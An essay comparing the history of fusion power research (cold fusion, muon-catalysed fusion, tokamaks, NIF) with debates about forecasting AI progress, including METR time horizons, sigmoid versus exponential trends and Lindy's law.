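Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1940s, so far without success. They have tried several routes and understand fusion well enough to explain why each one has fallen short. These explanations differ so much that failure to date is close to decisive evidence against one route and almost no evidence against another.

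Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a neutron and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), about two million times as much energy as burning a molecule of natural gas.

The nuclei are hard to bring together because both are positively charged and repel each other more strongly as they approach. The strong nuclear force would bind them, but it reaches only a few femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre), and the nuclei in an ordinary hydrogen molecule are about 74,000 femtometres apart. Quantum mechanics allows nuclei to sometimes tunnel through the repulsion without enough energy to overcome it, but the chance of this falls extremely steeply with distance. Any fusion scheme therefore needs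 a way to bring nuclei very close together.

### The sun and the hydrogen bomb

The sun sustains fusion through gravity, which squeezes its core and keeps it at about 15 million degrees. This proves that fusion can release energy, but the sun is a poor model for a power station. It gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from a volume of 1.4 × 10²⁷ cubic metres, or roughly a quarter of a watt per cubic metre. A resting human body produces thousands of times as much heat per cubic metre. The sun is bright because it is enormous, so to get useful power from a building, engineers have to make fusion go millions of times faster than it does in the sun.

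The hydrogen bomb is a closer existence proof, because people built it. It showed in 1952 that people can get more energy out of fusion than they put in. But the bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, and it leaves open whether anyone can build a machine that releases the energy in a controlled way, repeatedly, at a price people will pay.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They reported more heat than they thought chemical reactions could produce, along with small numbers of neutrons.

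The small number of neutrons was a serious problem for the claim. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in two ways, which are about equally common. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) lists product energies that add up to 4.03 MeV for one reaction and 3.27 MeV for the other, which also releases a neutron. The average is 3.65 MeV. One watt of fusion heat, or about 6.2 × 10¹² MeV per second, therefore takes about 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second. Half of them produce a neutron, which makes about 850 billion neutrons a second, enough to give anyone standing next to the cell a fatal dose within an hour or so. Fleischmann and Pons had reported only a tiny fraction of that number, and they were in good health.

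*Cold fusion remains elusive* (Greshko, 2019) recounts that other laboratories could not readily reproduce the heat either. Believers replied that the palladium in those experiments had not absorbed enough deuterium, or that an unknown reaction was producing heat without neutrons. The first reply resembles the complaint that a bad harness held a model back, and it deserved consideration. But it cannot explain why neutrons were missing from the cells that supposedly worked. The second requires a new kind of nuclear reaction that no accepted theory explains.

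A US Department of Energy panel examined the evidence for cold fusion in 1989. It found no convincing sign of a new nuclear process and advised against special funding. The National Cold Fusion Institute, which the state of Utah had founded, closed in 1991. The department reviewed the evidence again in 2004, and the reviewers came to much the same conclusion, although they were about evenly divided over whether some cells had produced unexplained heat.

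Google spent about $10 million on another search, according to Pocketmags' *Google funds cold fusion research*. Its scientists suspected that their colleagues had given up too early. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reports that efforts at several institutions "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". The researchers still would not call the case closed, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). The physicist Frank Close, a critic of the project, agrees that nobody can prove a negative in science. But he also says, in Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*, that a vast amount of established science makes cold fusion impossible. Thirty years of failed experiments would be much weaker evidence against cold fusion if physicists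 had no theory of why nuclei stay apart.

In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball thinks a later paper in Nature vindicated the team. In that paper's experiment, the researchers fired fast deuterium ions at palladium and found that forcing extra deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by about 15 per cent. The ions still had to move fast to get near other nuclei, and the apparatus used vastly more energy than it released, so the result does not support the 1989 claim.

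Cold fusion, the attempt to fuse nuclei inside palladium, failed. Anyone who concluded in 1990 that fusion power was therefore impossible would have been generalizing from one approach to all approaches, even though fusion powers the sun. The failure did not change the prospects of machines that heat the fuel to millions of degrees, because they never relied on palladium.

### Muon-catalysed fusion

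Another kind of room-temperature fusion is real and depends on the muon, a short-lived particle that resembles an electron but has 207 times the mass. When a muon takes an electron's place in a hydrogen molecule, it orbits much closer in, which brings the nuclei to about 280 femtometres apart. They then fuse within about a trillionth of a second. Charles Frank suggested the idea in 1947, and Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley discovered the effect by accident in 1956. Alvarez later recalled that for a few hours they thought they had solved humanity's fuel problem for good.

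Yin, Kou and Chen (2026), in *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion*, set out why they had not. After a fusion the muon usually comes free and can bring about another one. Sooner or later it either decays, which takes 2.2 millionths of a second on average, or sticks to the alpha particle that the fusion has just produced. The average number of fusions per muon is

*X* = 1 / (λ/*c* + ω)

where λ is the rate at which muons decay, *c* is the number of cycles a muon can complete per second, and ω is the probability that it sticks after any one fusion. With a decay rate of 4.55 × 10⁵ per second, 2 × 10⁸ cycles per second and a sticking probability of 0.45 per cent, this gives 1 / (0.0023 + 0.0045), or about 148. An experiment at Los Alamos measured about 150.

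Each fusion releases 17.6 MeV, so 150 fusions release 2.64 GeV. Producing a muon at an accelerator and delivering it to the fuel takes about 5 GeV. The process returns only 53 per cent of that energy and would need about 284 fusions per muon to break even.

Speeding up the cycle would not be enough. Even if a muon completed its cycles infinitely fast and so never had time to decay, it would still stick after an average of about 222 fusions (1/0.0045). Those would release 3.9 GeV, which is less than the energy needed to make the muon. Most of the energy also comes out as heat, but an accelerator runs on electricity, so a power station would need to do far better than break even. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) puts a comfortable margin at around 1,000 fusions per muon.

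This ceiling, however, changes with the energy needed to make a muon, as Kou and Chen (2026) show in *A Lawson-inspired Cycle-Closure Criterion for Deuterium–Tritium Muon-Catalyzed Fusion*. They count 20.4 MeV of useful energy per fusion, which includes some extra energy recovered by the surrounding equipment. At 5 GeV per muon, breaking even then requires a sticking probability below 0.41 per cent, but the values they take from past experiments range from 0.45 to 0.57 per cent. At 3 GeV per muon, the limit rises to 0.68 per cent, and all those values fall below it. But if only 40 per cent of the energy is usable, a muon that takes 5 GeV to make must catalyse 613 fusions to break even, which requires a sticking probability below 0.16 per cent.

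Researchers are still trying to get more fusions from each muon. *The MuFusE Large-Volume Diamond Anvil Cell for Exploring Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (2026) describes equipment for trying higher pressures and temperatures. Yin and colleagues propose aligning the spins of the muons and the nuclei, which they calculate would lower the sticking probability to about 0.34 per cent and raise the yield to 193 fusions per muon. For a more optimistic version of this method alone, their formula gives 214 fusions, which would return about 75 per cent of the energy put in, although they report 292 fusions and breaking even. They get above break-even by combining the method with several others, and they acknowledge that these are projections from a model that no experiment has confirmed.

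### Hot fusion and the Lawson criterion

Most fusion research uses heat. At high enough temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and some of the nuclei collide fast enough to fuse. Tokamaks are ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. Laser facilities compress a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that much of it can fuse before it flies apart.

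In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions such a plasma has to meet. Physicists usually give its temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Below 4.3 keV, a plasma of deuterium and tritium radiates more energy than its alpha particles can replace, however well the machine insulates it.

Above that temperature, what matters is how dense the plasma is and how long it holds its heat. Take *n* nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium, at temperature *T*. Leaving radiation aside for simplicity, the alpha particles heat each cubic metre at a rate of *n*²*R*ε/4, where *R* measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and ε is the 3.5 MeV that each alpha particle carries. The nuclei and electrons together contain 3*nT* of heat per cubic metre, and if they lose it over a time τ, the loss is 3*nT*/τ.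 The plasma keeps itself hot if the heating at least equals the loss. Rearranging that condition and multiplying by *T* gives

*nT*τ ≥ 12*T*² / (*R*ε)

The left-hand side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The right-hand side is smallest at around 14 keV, where it is roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. A plasma that keeps itself hot has reached ignition.

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected the results of fusion experiments since the 1950s. These are some of the magnetic machines:

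| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | up to 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1957 and 1995 the figure rose almost 900,000-fold, doubling about every two years. Two more doublings would have brought it to the threshold, so someone who extended the line would have expected ignition around 1999. But no tokamak has beaten TFTR's record since. The next step needed a much larger machine, and ITER, the international project to build one, has taken decades.

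The triple product also made TFTR look closer than it was. Its plasma was hotter than 40 keV, well above the temperature at which the required triple product is lowest, and its best shots produced only 28 per cent as much fusion power as the heating power they received. Wurzel and Hsu warn that a high temperature cannot simply make up for low density or a short confinement time, or the other way round. The MagLIF experiment, for instance, achieved a triple product that would mean break-even in a tokamak at about 20 keV, but its fuel was at only 2.6 keV.

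### Ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The US National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a small fuel capsule. It opened in 2009, and its managers planned to reach ignition by 2012 but missed that date. In 2013 the energy released by fusion was about 1 per cent of the laser energy, and in March 2021 it was still only 7 per cent. Five months later it was 69 per cent, because the fuel had become hot enough for the alpha particles from fusion to heat the surrounding fuel, which then fused and made more alpha particles.

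On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. It was the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than the target received. The record, set in April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of just over 4. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, attributes part of the improvement in such shots to a change in the capsule's shell. The designers replaced a sharp-edged layer of tungsten with one that has gradual edges, and got up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as in the nearest comparable shot.

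NIF is still not a power station. It draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and even its record shot released only about 3 per cent as much energy. A commercial plant could use more efficient lasers, but Wurzel and Hsu still expect it to need a gain of about 100. They expect a plant that holds the plasma with magnets to need about 20. Suppose a laser plant turns 10 per cent of its electricity into light and 40 per cent of its heat back into electricity. From 100 units of electricity, it makes 10 units of light. At a gain of 100, these release 1,000 units of heat, which produce 400 units of electricity and leave 300 to sell. At NIF's record gain, the same plant would produce only about 17 units. A commercial laser plant would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second.

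### Decades of missed dates

People have predicted fusion power too early since the 1950s. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha expected a method of controlling fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed the laboratory that ran the ZETA fusion experiment, said he was 90 per cent certain that its neutrons came from a plasma hot enough for fusion, but his staff had to withdraw the claim within months. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that set a goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000. ITER's managers once planned to start using deuterium and tritium in 2035, but Wurzel and Hsu now list 2039. They give 2027 for SPARC, a smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. That date is also later than the company first announced.

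A lack of money caused some of the delay. In 1976, US planners drew up schedules for several budgets and warned that with the smallest, a working reactor might never be built. Budgets later fell to about that level or lower. The missed dates therefore count heavily against anyone who promised fusion soon, but they are weak evidence that hot fusion cannot work, especially since the triple product rose throughout the first four decades.

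Private companies now announce records of their own every few months. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion, a Canadian firm, heated a plasma past 1 keV in October 2026. The company's next target is 10 keV, according to OKDIARIO's *A Canadian fusion machine just tripled its plasma temperature to 8.4 million°C*. In August, NNSA (2026), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, announced that Pacific Fusion had broken ground on a research campus in New Mexico. The same month, Fuse claimed to have produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, the most of any commercial fusion company, according to Proctor's *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (2026). Even if every neutron came from fusing deuterium with tritium, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy. NIF's record shot released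 over two million times as much.

Such comparisons are a little unfair to the companies. Wurzel and Hsu explain that most of them chose less proven designs because they expect these to be cheaper to build and easier for the public to accept. A power station needs both of these qualities as well as energy gain. So far, hot fusion has only partly demonstrated energy gain and has not demonstrated the other two. Costs might still limit its use.

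### Which kind of failure is an AI failure?

These routes failed in three different ways. The effect claimed for cold fusion did not exist, muon-catalysed fusion is real but its yield is limited, and hot fusion seems sound but slow to develop. An AI approach that cannot yet do a task could be in any of these positions.

An AI capability would be like cold fusion if it vanished whenever outsiders tested it properly. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this on the Duke University games, where its success with a hand-built harness did not carry over to an unfamiliar game. Cold fusion should have produced neutrons, and they were missing. Claims about AI can be tested in the same way, by asking what else would have to be true if the capability were real. A model that can add should be able to add numbers it has never seen, whether the question is about trophies or apples. LLMs as a family are clearly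 not a case of cold fusion, because ARC Prize, rather than the company that made the model, tested GPT-6 Astra on the games where it did so well.

A ceiling is harder to establish, because it requires a loss that more effort can't reduce, just as faster cycling doesn't reduce the probability that a muon sticks. Much the same arithmetic applies to LLMs on long tasks. If each step carries an independent 0.45 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, a model will take about 222 steps on average to make one, however fast it works. A critic who could show that scaling and further training never push the mistake rate below some value would have found a ceiling for unaided models. But developers can add checks that catch mistakes, much as researchers hope to knock stuck muons loose. The system that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi relied on such checks.

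The theorem about transformers that answer in one pass is AI's closest equivalent to the muon calculation. Both set limits that depend on conditions engineers could change, and chain of thought changed the theorem's condition by letting transformers generate intermediate steps before answering.

An approach is more likely to be sound if its results keep improving and developers can find the cause of each failure, fix it and get about the improvement they expected. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 fits this description, since the score nearly tripled once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning. An approach can still be sound after a long period of poor results. In 2021, NIF was nine years past its deadline, and its results seemed to have reached a limit until the fuel began to heat itself.

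Critics such as LeCun and Byrnes believe that LLMs have a ceiling below human intelligence, while many developers believe that LLMs can reach it. Each side may be right about different capabilities. Results on ARC-AGI suggest a ceiling for models trained only to predict text, but nobody has calculated where it is or explained it as well as physicists can explain muon sticking.

### Where the comparison breaks down

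Fusion researchers know from theory how much heat, density and time they need. AI developers have no comparable theory. They can measure how well a model predicts text, but no equation gives the score at which a model becomes able to run a company or do original science. Benchmarks are a poor substitute, and even GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 did not settle whether it was AGI. Without a known threshold, nobody can say how far away the goal is, and it is much harder to distinguish a permanent limit from a temporary slowdown.

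The existence proofs for fusion power and intelligence also differ in scale. Nobody can build a power station that works the way the sun does, because the sun's method requires the sun's size. The human brain is small, so it shows that intelligence is possible on a scale engineers can work with.

Fusion has also been slow for reasons that mostly do not apply to AI. A new tokamak can take decades to build, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can correct a mistake in the next one. A fusion machine that returns 60 per cent of its heating power has no electricity to sell, but a language model that can do 60 per cent of someone's work may already earn revenue that helps to fund its successor. Fusion's long history of missed dates is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take, even if the two fields turn out to have the same kind of difficulty.

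Finally, a failed fusion route leaves little that the next one can use. Palladium electrodes from cold fusion experiments, for example, are no help in building a tokamak. AI approaches have more in common. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that if researchers found a better approach than LLMs in 2030, any leading laboratory could quickly use it to train models the size of a human brain, because the laboratory would already have the computers. That is plausible for another kind of neural network, but those computers would not help much if the better approach needed different hardware, or a robot body that had to learn by acting in the physical world in real time.

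## Extrapolating from past progress

Optimists infer from past progress that AI will gain a capability it still lacks. This inference requires a measure of progress that has risen steadily, will keep rising for long enough, and covers the missing capability. The triple product, a measure of progress in fusion research, rose steadily until 1995 and then stalled.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that people cite most often in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and expresses the difficulty of each task as the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

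P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours or saves anyone that much time. To calculate the time saved, researchers would also have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output (METR, 2026).

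In the table below, the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR (2026) published in January. The value for Opus 4.6 is the one Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's running chart. The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, where Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information.

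| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. The next table uses the doubling times from *Time Horizon 1.1* to show how long it would take, at each rate, for the horizon to grow from one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours).

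| Line starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's update of November 2026, which is about tenfold growth a year.

### How reliable are the numbers?

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before that update. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, explains that it had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, even a shorter range that mattered earlier had only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

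The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. For the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

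These errors matter less than they seem to, because growth is so fast. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 per cent error equals about a month of progress. Even a tenfold error would change the date when models reach a given horizon by only about ten months. An error in the growth rate matters more, because its effect increases with every year of the forecast.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds another problem. He reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in time horizons took relatively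 little improvement in the models, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

Even a perfectly measured trend becomes a poor guide far ahead. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied this problem in 2016 using the costs of many technologies, which they treated as random walks with a steady drift. In the simplest version, the logarithm of some quantity rises each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with variance σ². A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from *m* years of data and predicts *k* years ahead. The variance of the error is then

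σ² × (*k* + *k*²/*m*)

Forecast errors come from future shocks and from uncertainty about the underlying growth rate. With seven years of data, the two contribute equally to the error in a forecast seven years ahead. If the typical yearly shock is one doubling, the typical error is a factor of about 2 after one year, 13 after seven, and 90 after fourteen. Even these figures assume that the underlying growth rate never changes.

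### The first-step fallacy

Even if horizons keep growing, future systems may still lack the missing capability. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, thought early results had misled his colleagues. They had got computers to translate badly and supposed they were a good part of the way to translating well. Bar-Hillel answered that going from no translation to a bad one is a much smaller step than going from a bad one to a good one. Dreyfus later made this "first-step fallacy" central to his criticism of AI. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

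Carlini's examples of towers and hot-air balloons illustrate the same point, but only because physics limits how high they can go. The first-step fallacy is a reason to ask for evidence that progress will continue, but it isn't evidence that progress will stop.

Bar-Hillel's best example was translating the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. To see that "pen" means a playpen, a computer has to know how big boxes and pens usually are. In 1960 he claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He was right about the programs of his time, and gradual improvements to them did not produce good translators. LLMs now understand such sentences without difficulty, so the larger step was possible with a different approach.

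In his June 2026 correction to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes restates his view as the claim that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that transformative AI needs. No upward trend in performance can refute this version, because a trend in METR's tasks is evidence only about tasks that resemble them, just as Stockfish's steady progress is evidence only about chess.

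The comparison with Stockfish is unfair to LLMs in one respect, because Stockfish's programmers built it only to play chess, whereas developers train a single LLM on many subjects and see it improve in many of them at once. Still, *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the 14 tasks it examined were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which test skills that OpenAI openly targets in training. If developers train models on exactly the skills METR measures, the horizon will grow faster than general ability.

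### Work that is hard to check

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and some that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check, but did worse on other tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

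A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can automatically reward code that runs or a correct sum. Choosing a research direction is harder to reward, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. But these tests are also new, so there is no trend in the scores yet. A low first score here is as weak a guide to future performance as the score of 0.37 per cent was when ARC-AGI-3 came out.

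Performance on real work provides another check on the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR-style projections with figures from inside two AI companies. He puts the horizon for 80 per cent success on actual research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's. Projections based on METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he says the gap is growing.

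Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general skill, while Naam reports an estimate that a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might then take an OpenAI researcher four hours. That would nearly reconcile METR's result for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. But a tenfold difference would not close a 33-fold gap at 80 per cent success.

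OpenAI also gives figures for March, which make a rough comparison possible:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

I fitted METR's curve to these numbers, using the geometric midpoint of each range as the length of its tasks. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's own tasks. But the 80 per cent horizon barely changes, going from about 13 to 16 minutes. This 80 per cent result is fragile because it relies on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table, though it happens to match Naam's figure.

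If it is right, the models have become much better at attempting long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so someone who wants to delegate a job without checking it will see much less progress than METR's chart suggests. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of attempts to launch one.

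### Exponentials and sigmoids

No trend can grow exponentially for ever, and many eventually follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens. The number of people infected in an epidemic is a standard example, because the disease runs out of people to infect. The simplest sigmoid is

*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the time at which *y* reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 makes no difference, and *y* grows like an ordinary exponential. The gap between the two curves, as a fraction of the exponential, is exactly *y*/*K*. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, a sigmoid is therefore only 1 per cent below the exponential.

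Suppose three time horizons all start at one minute and at first double at the same rate. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 100,000 minutes (about ten months of full-time work), and one has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours).

| Initial doubling periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
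| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |

After eight periods, the horizon that will soon level off is only 20 per cent below the one that never will. METR's correction of March 2026 was of that size, and the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 was far larger. A sigmoid fitted to such data will have a ceiling, but its position depends largely on small errors in the last few points. An exponential fit assumes that there is no ceiling.

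A sigmoid's growth rate falls as it approaches its ceiling, so a clear and lasting slowdown would be evidence that a ceiling is near. But METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. That doesn't rule out a ceiling, because several sigmoids can follow one another. Alexander (2026) gives the airspeed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits, and a better engine took over. The series ended at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody wanted to pay for the next engine.

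A test score can't exceed 100 per cent, so every test that models master produces an S-shaped curve, whether or not their abilities keep improving. A time horizon has no maximum, which makes it a better measure for extrapolation, at least until models can complete the longest tasks used to measure it.

### Flattening that came too early

People who say that every exponential becomes a sigmoid are right, but Alexander objects that they often assume the curve is about to bend. He gives three examples.

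The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates in various countries would soon level off. The rates kept falling at the same pace, although South Korea's may have stopped falling in 2025.

The second case is solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. The agency's scenarios describe what would follow from particular policies, and it does not present them as forecasts. But anyone who used them as forecasts would have underestimated new installations each time.

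Alexander's favourite example involves METR's own data. Early in 2026, a team from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school fitted several curves to the time horizons and concluded that growth would probably flatten soon. As Alexander tells it, the next model released was already above the predicted curve. One model with a wide margin of error would be weak evidence, but the later results in METR's November update also show no flattening.

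Cotra made a milder version of the same mistake. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, which was higher than the long-run trend implied, and gave only a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By early March, she had concluded from Opus 4.6 that her forecast was much too low. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra has reached that upper figure, though on a different set of tasks.

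Alexander picked his cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Someone else could collect trends that stopped sooner than people expected, starting with fusion's triple product. In each of Alexander's cases, though, the forecasters seem to have had no good account of where the limit was. They expected the trend to bend because the growth or decline had already lasted a long time.

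### Lindy's law

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In his example, a visitor should not expect a geyser to erupt within the hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but an eruption that soon is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago.

The rule follows from assuming that one has arrived at a random moment. Suppose a trend has lasted *t* years and will last *T* in total. If every moment of its life is equally likely, the fraction that has already passed, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least *s* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *s*, which means that this fraction is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). So

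P(at least *s* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of waiting more than an hour is 10/70, so the chance of an eruption within the hour is 86 per cent. For the other geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is about 1 in 880 million.

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made the AI trend seven years old in 2026. If *t* is the trend's age, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more years is *t*/(*t* + *s*). It therefore has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance, or 22 per cent, of ending sooner. The median further life is seven years, because the formula gives one half when *s* equals *t*. Alexander says such a trend should last another seven years "on average", but the mean is infinite because the chance of a very long life shrinks so slowly.

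The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's faster trend (2024) | 2 years | 50% | 17% |
| Alexander's era of scaling (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| Success of neural networks on ImageNet (2012) | 14 years | 13% | 58% |
| The first AI conference, at Dartmouth College (1956) | 70 years | 3% | 88% |

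These rows describe different trends, and each can end while the others continue. The rapid growth since 2024 could slow to the pace of 2019 to 2023, and AI would still be improving. But the formula can't be used to determine which trend matters for a missing capability, so someone who wants a particular answer can usually get it by choosing a suitable starting point.

Critics of the rule correctly point out that it must eventually fail. A person who applies it every day to a play will predict a long further run on the day the play closes. The same person will have predicted too short a further run throughout the first half, when more time remained than had passed. Over the whole run, the median forecast is therefore too low half the time and too high half the time, as a median should be.

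A better objection is that people rarely know little enough for the rule to apply. The formula holds only if, before learning the trend's age, one had no idea how long such trends last, even to within a factor of ten. Nobody would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180, because everyone knows roughly how long people live. Someone who knows nothing about AI can reasonably start from Lindy's law, but should rely on it less the more they learn about what has been driving the growth.

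Alexander largely agrees. He says that anyone who expects AI never to reach some dangerous level should either explain the process that will stop it or accept Lindy's law. That is a fair demand of someone who is certain. But Lindy's law gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years, and it does not show whether the trend includes the capability in question.

### Trends with known causes

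Carlini's best example of a trend that ended for a known reason is the US space programme. When the government created NASA in 1958, the agency received 0.1 per cent of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, reaching about 4 per cent. That growth could not continue, because seven more years of it would have taken NASA's share to 160 per cent of the budget. The share instead halved within five years, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Someone who looked only at the achievements of the 1960s might have expected a moon base soon and people on Mars not long after.

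AI's growth also depends on rising budgets. By Carlini's estimate, the most expensive training run for an LLM cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to tens of billions by 2029, which the largest companies might be able to pay. The next would bring it to tens of trillions by 2034, a large share of everything the world produces in a year, so spending on training can't keep growing at that rate until then.

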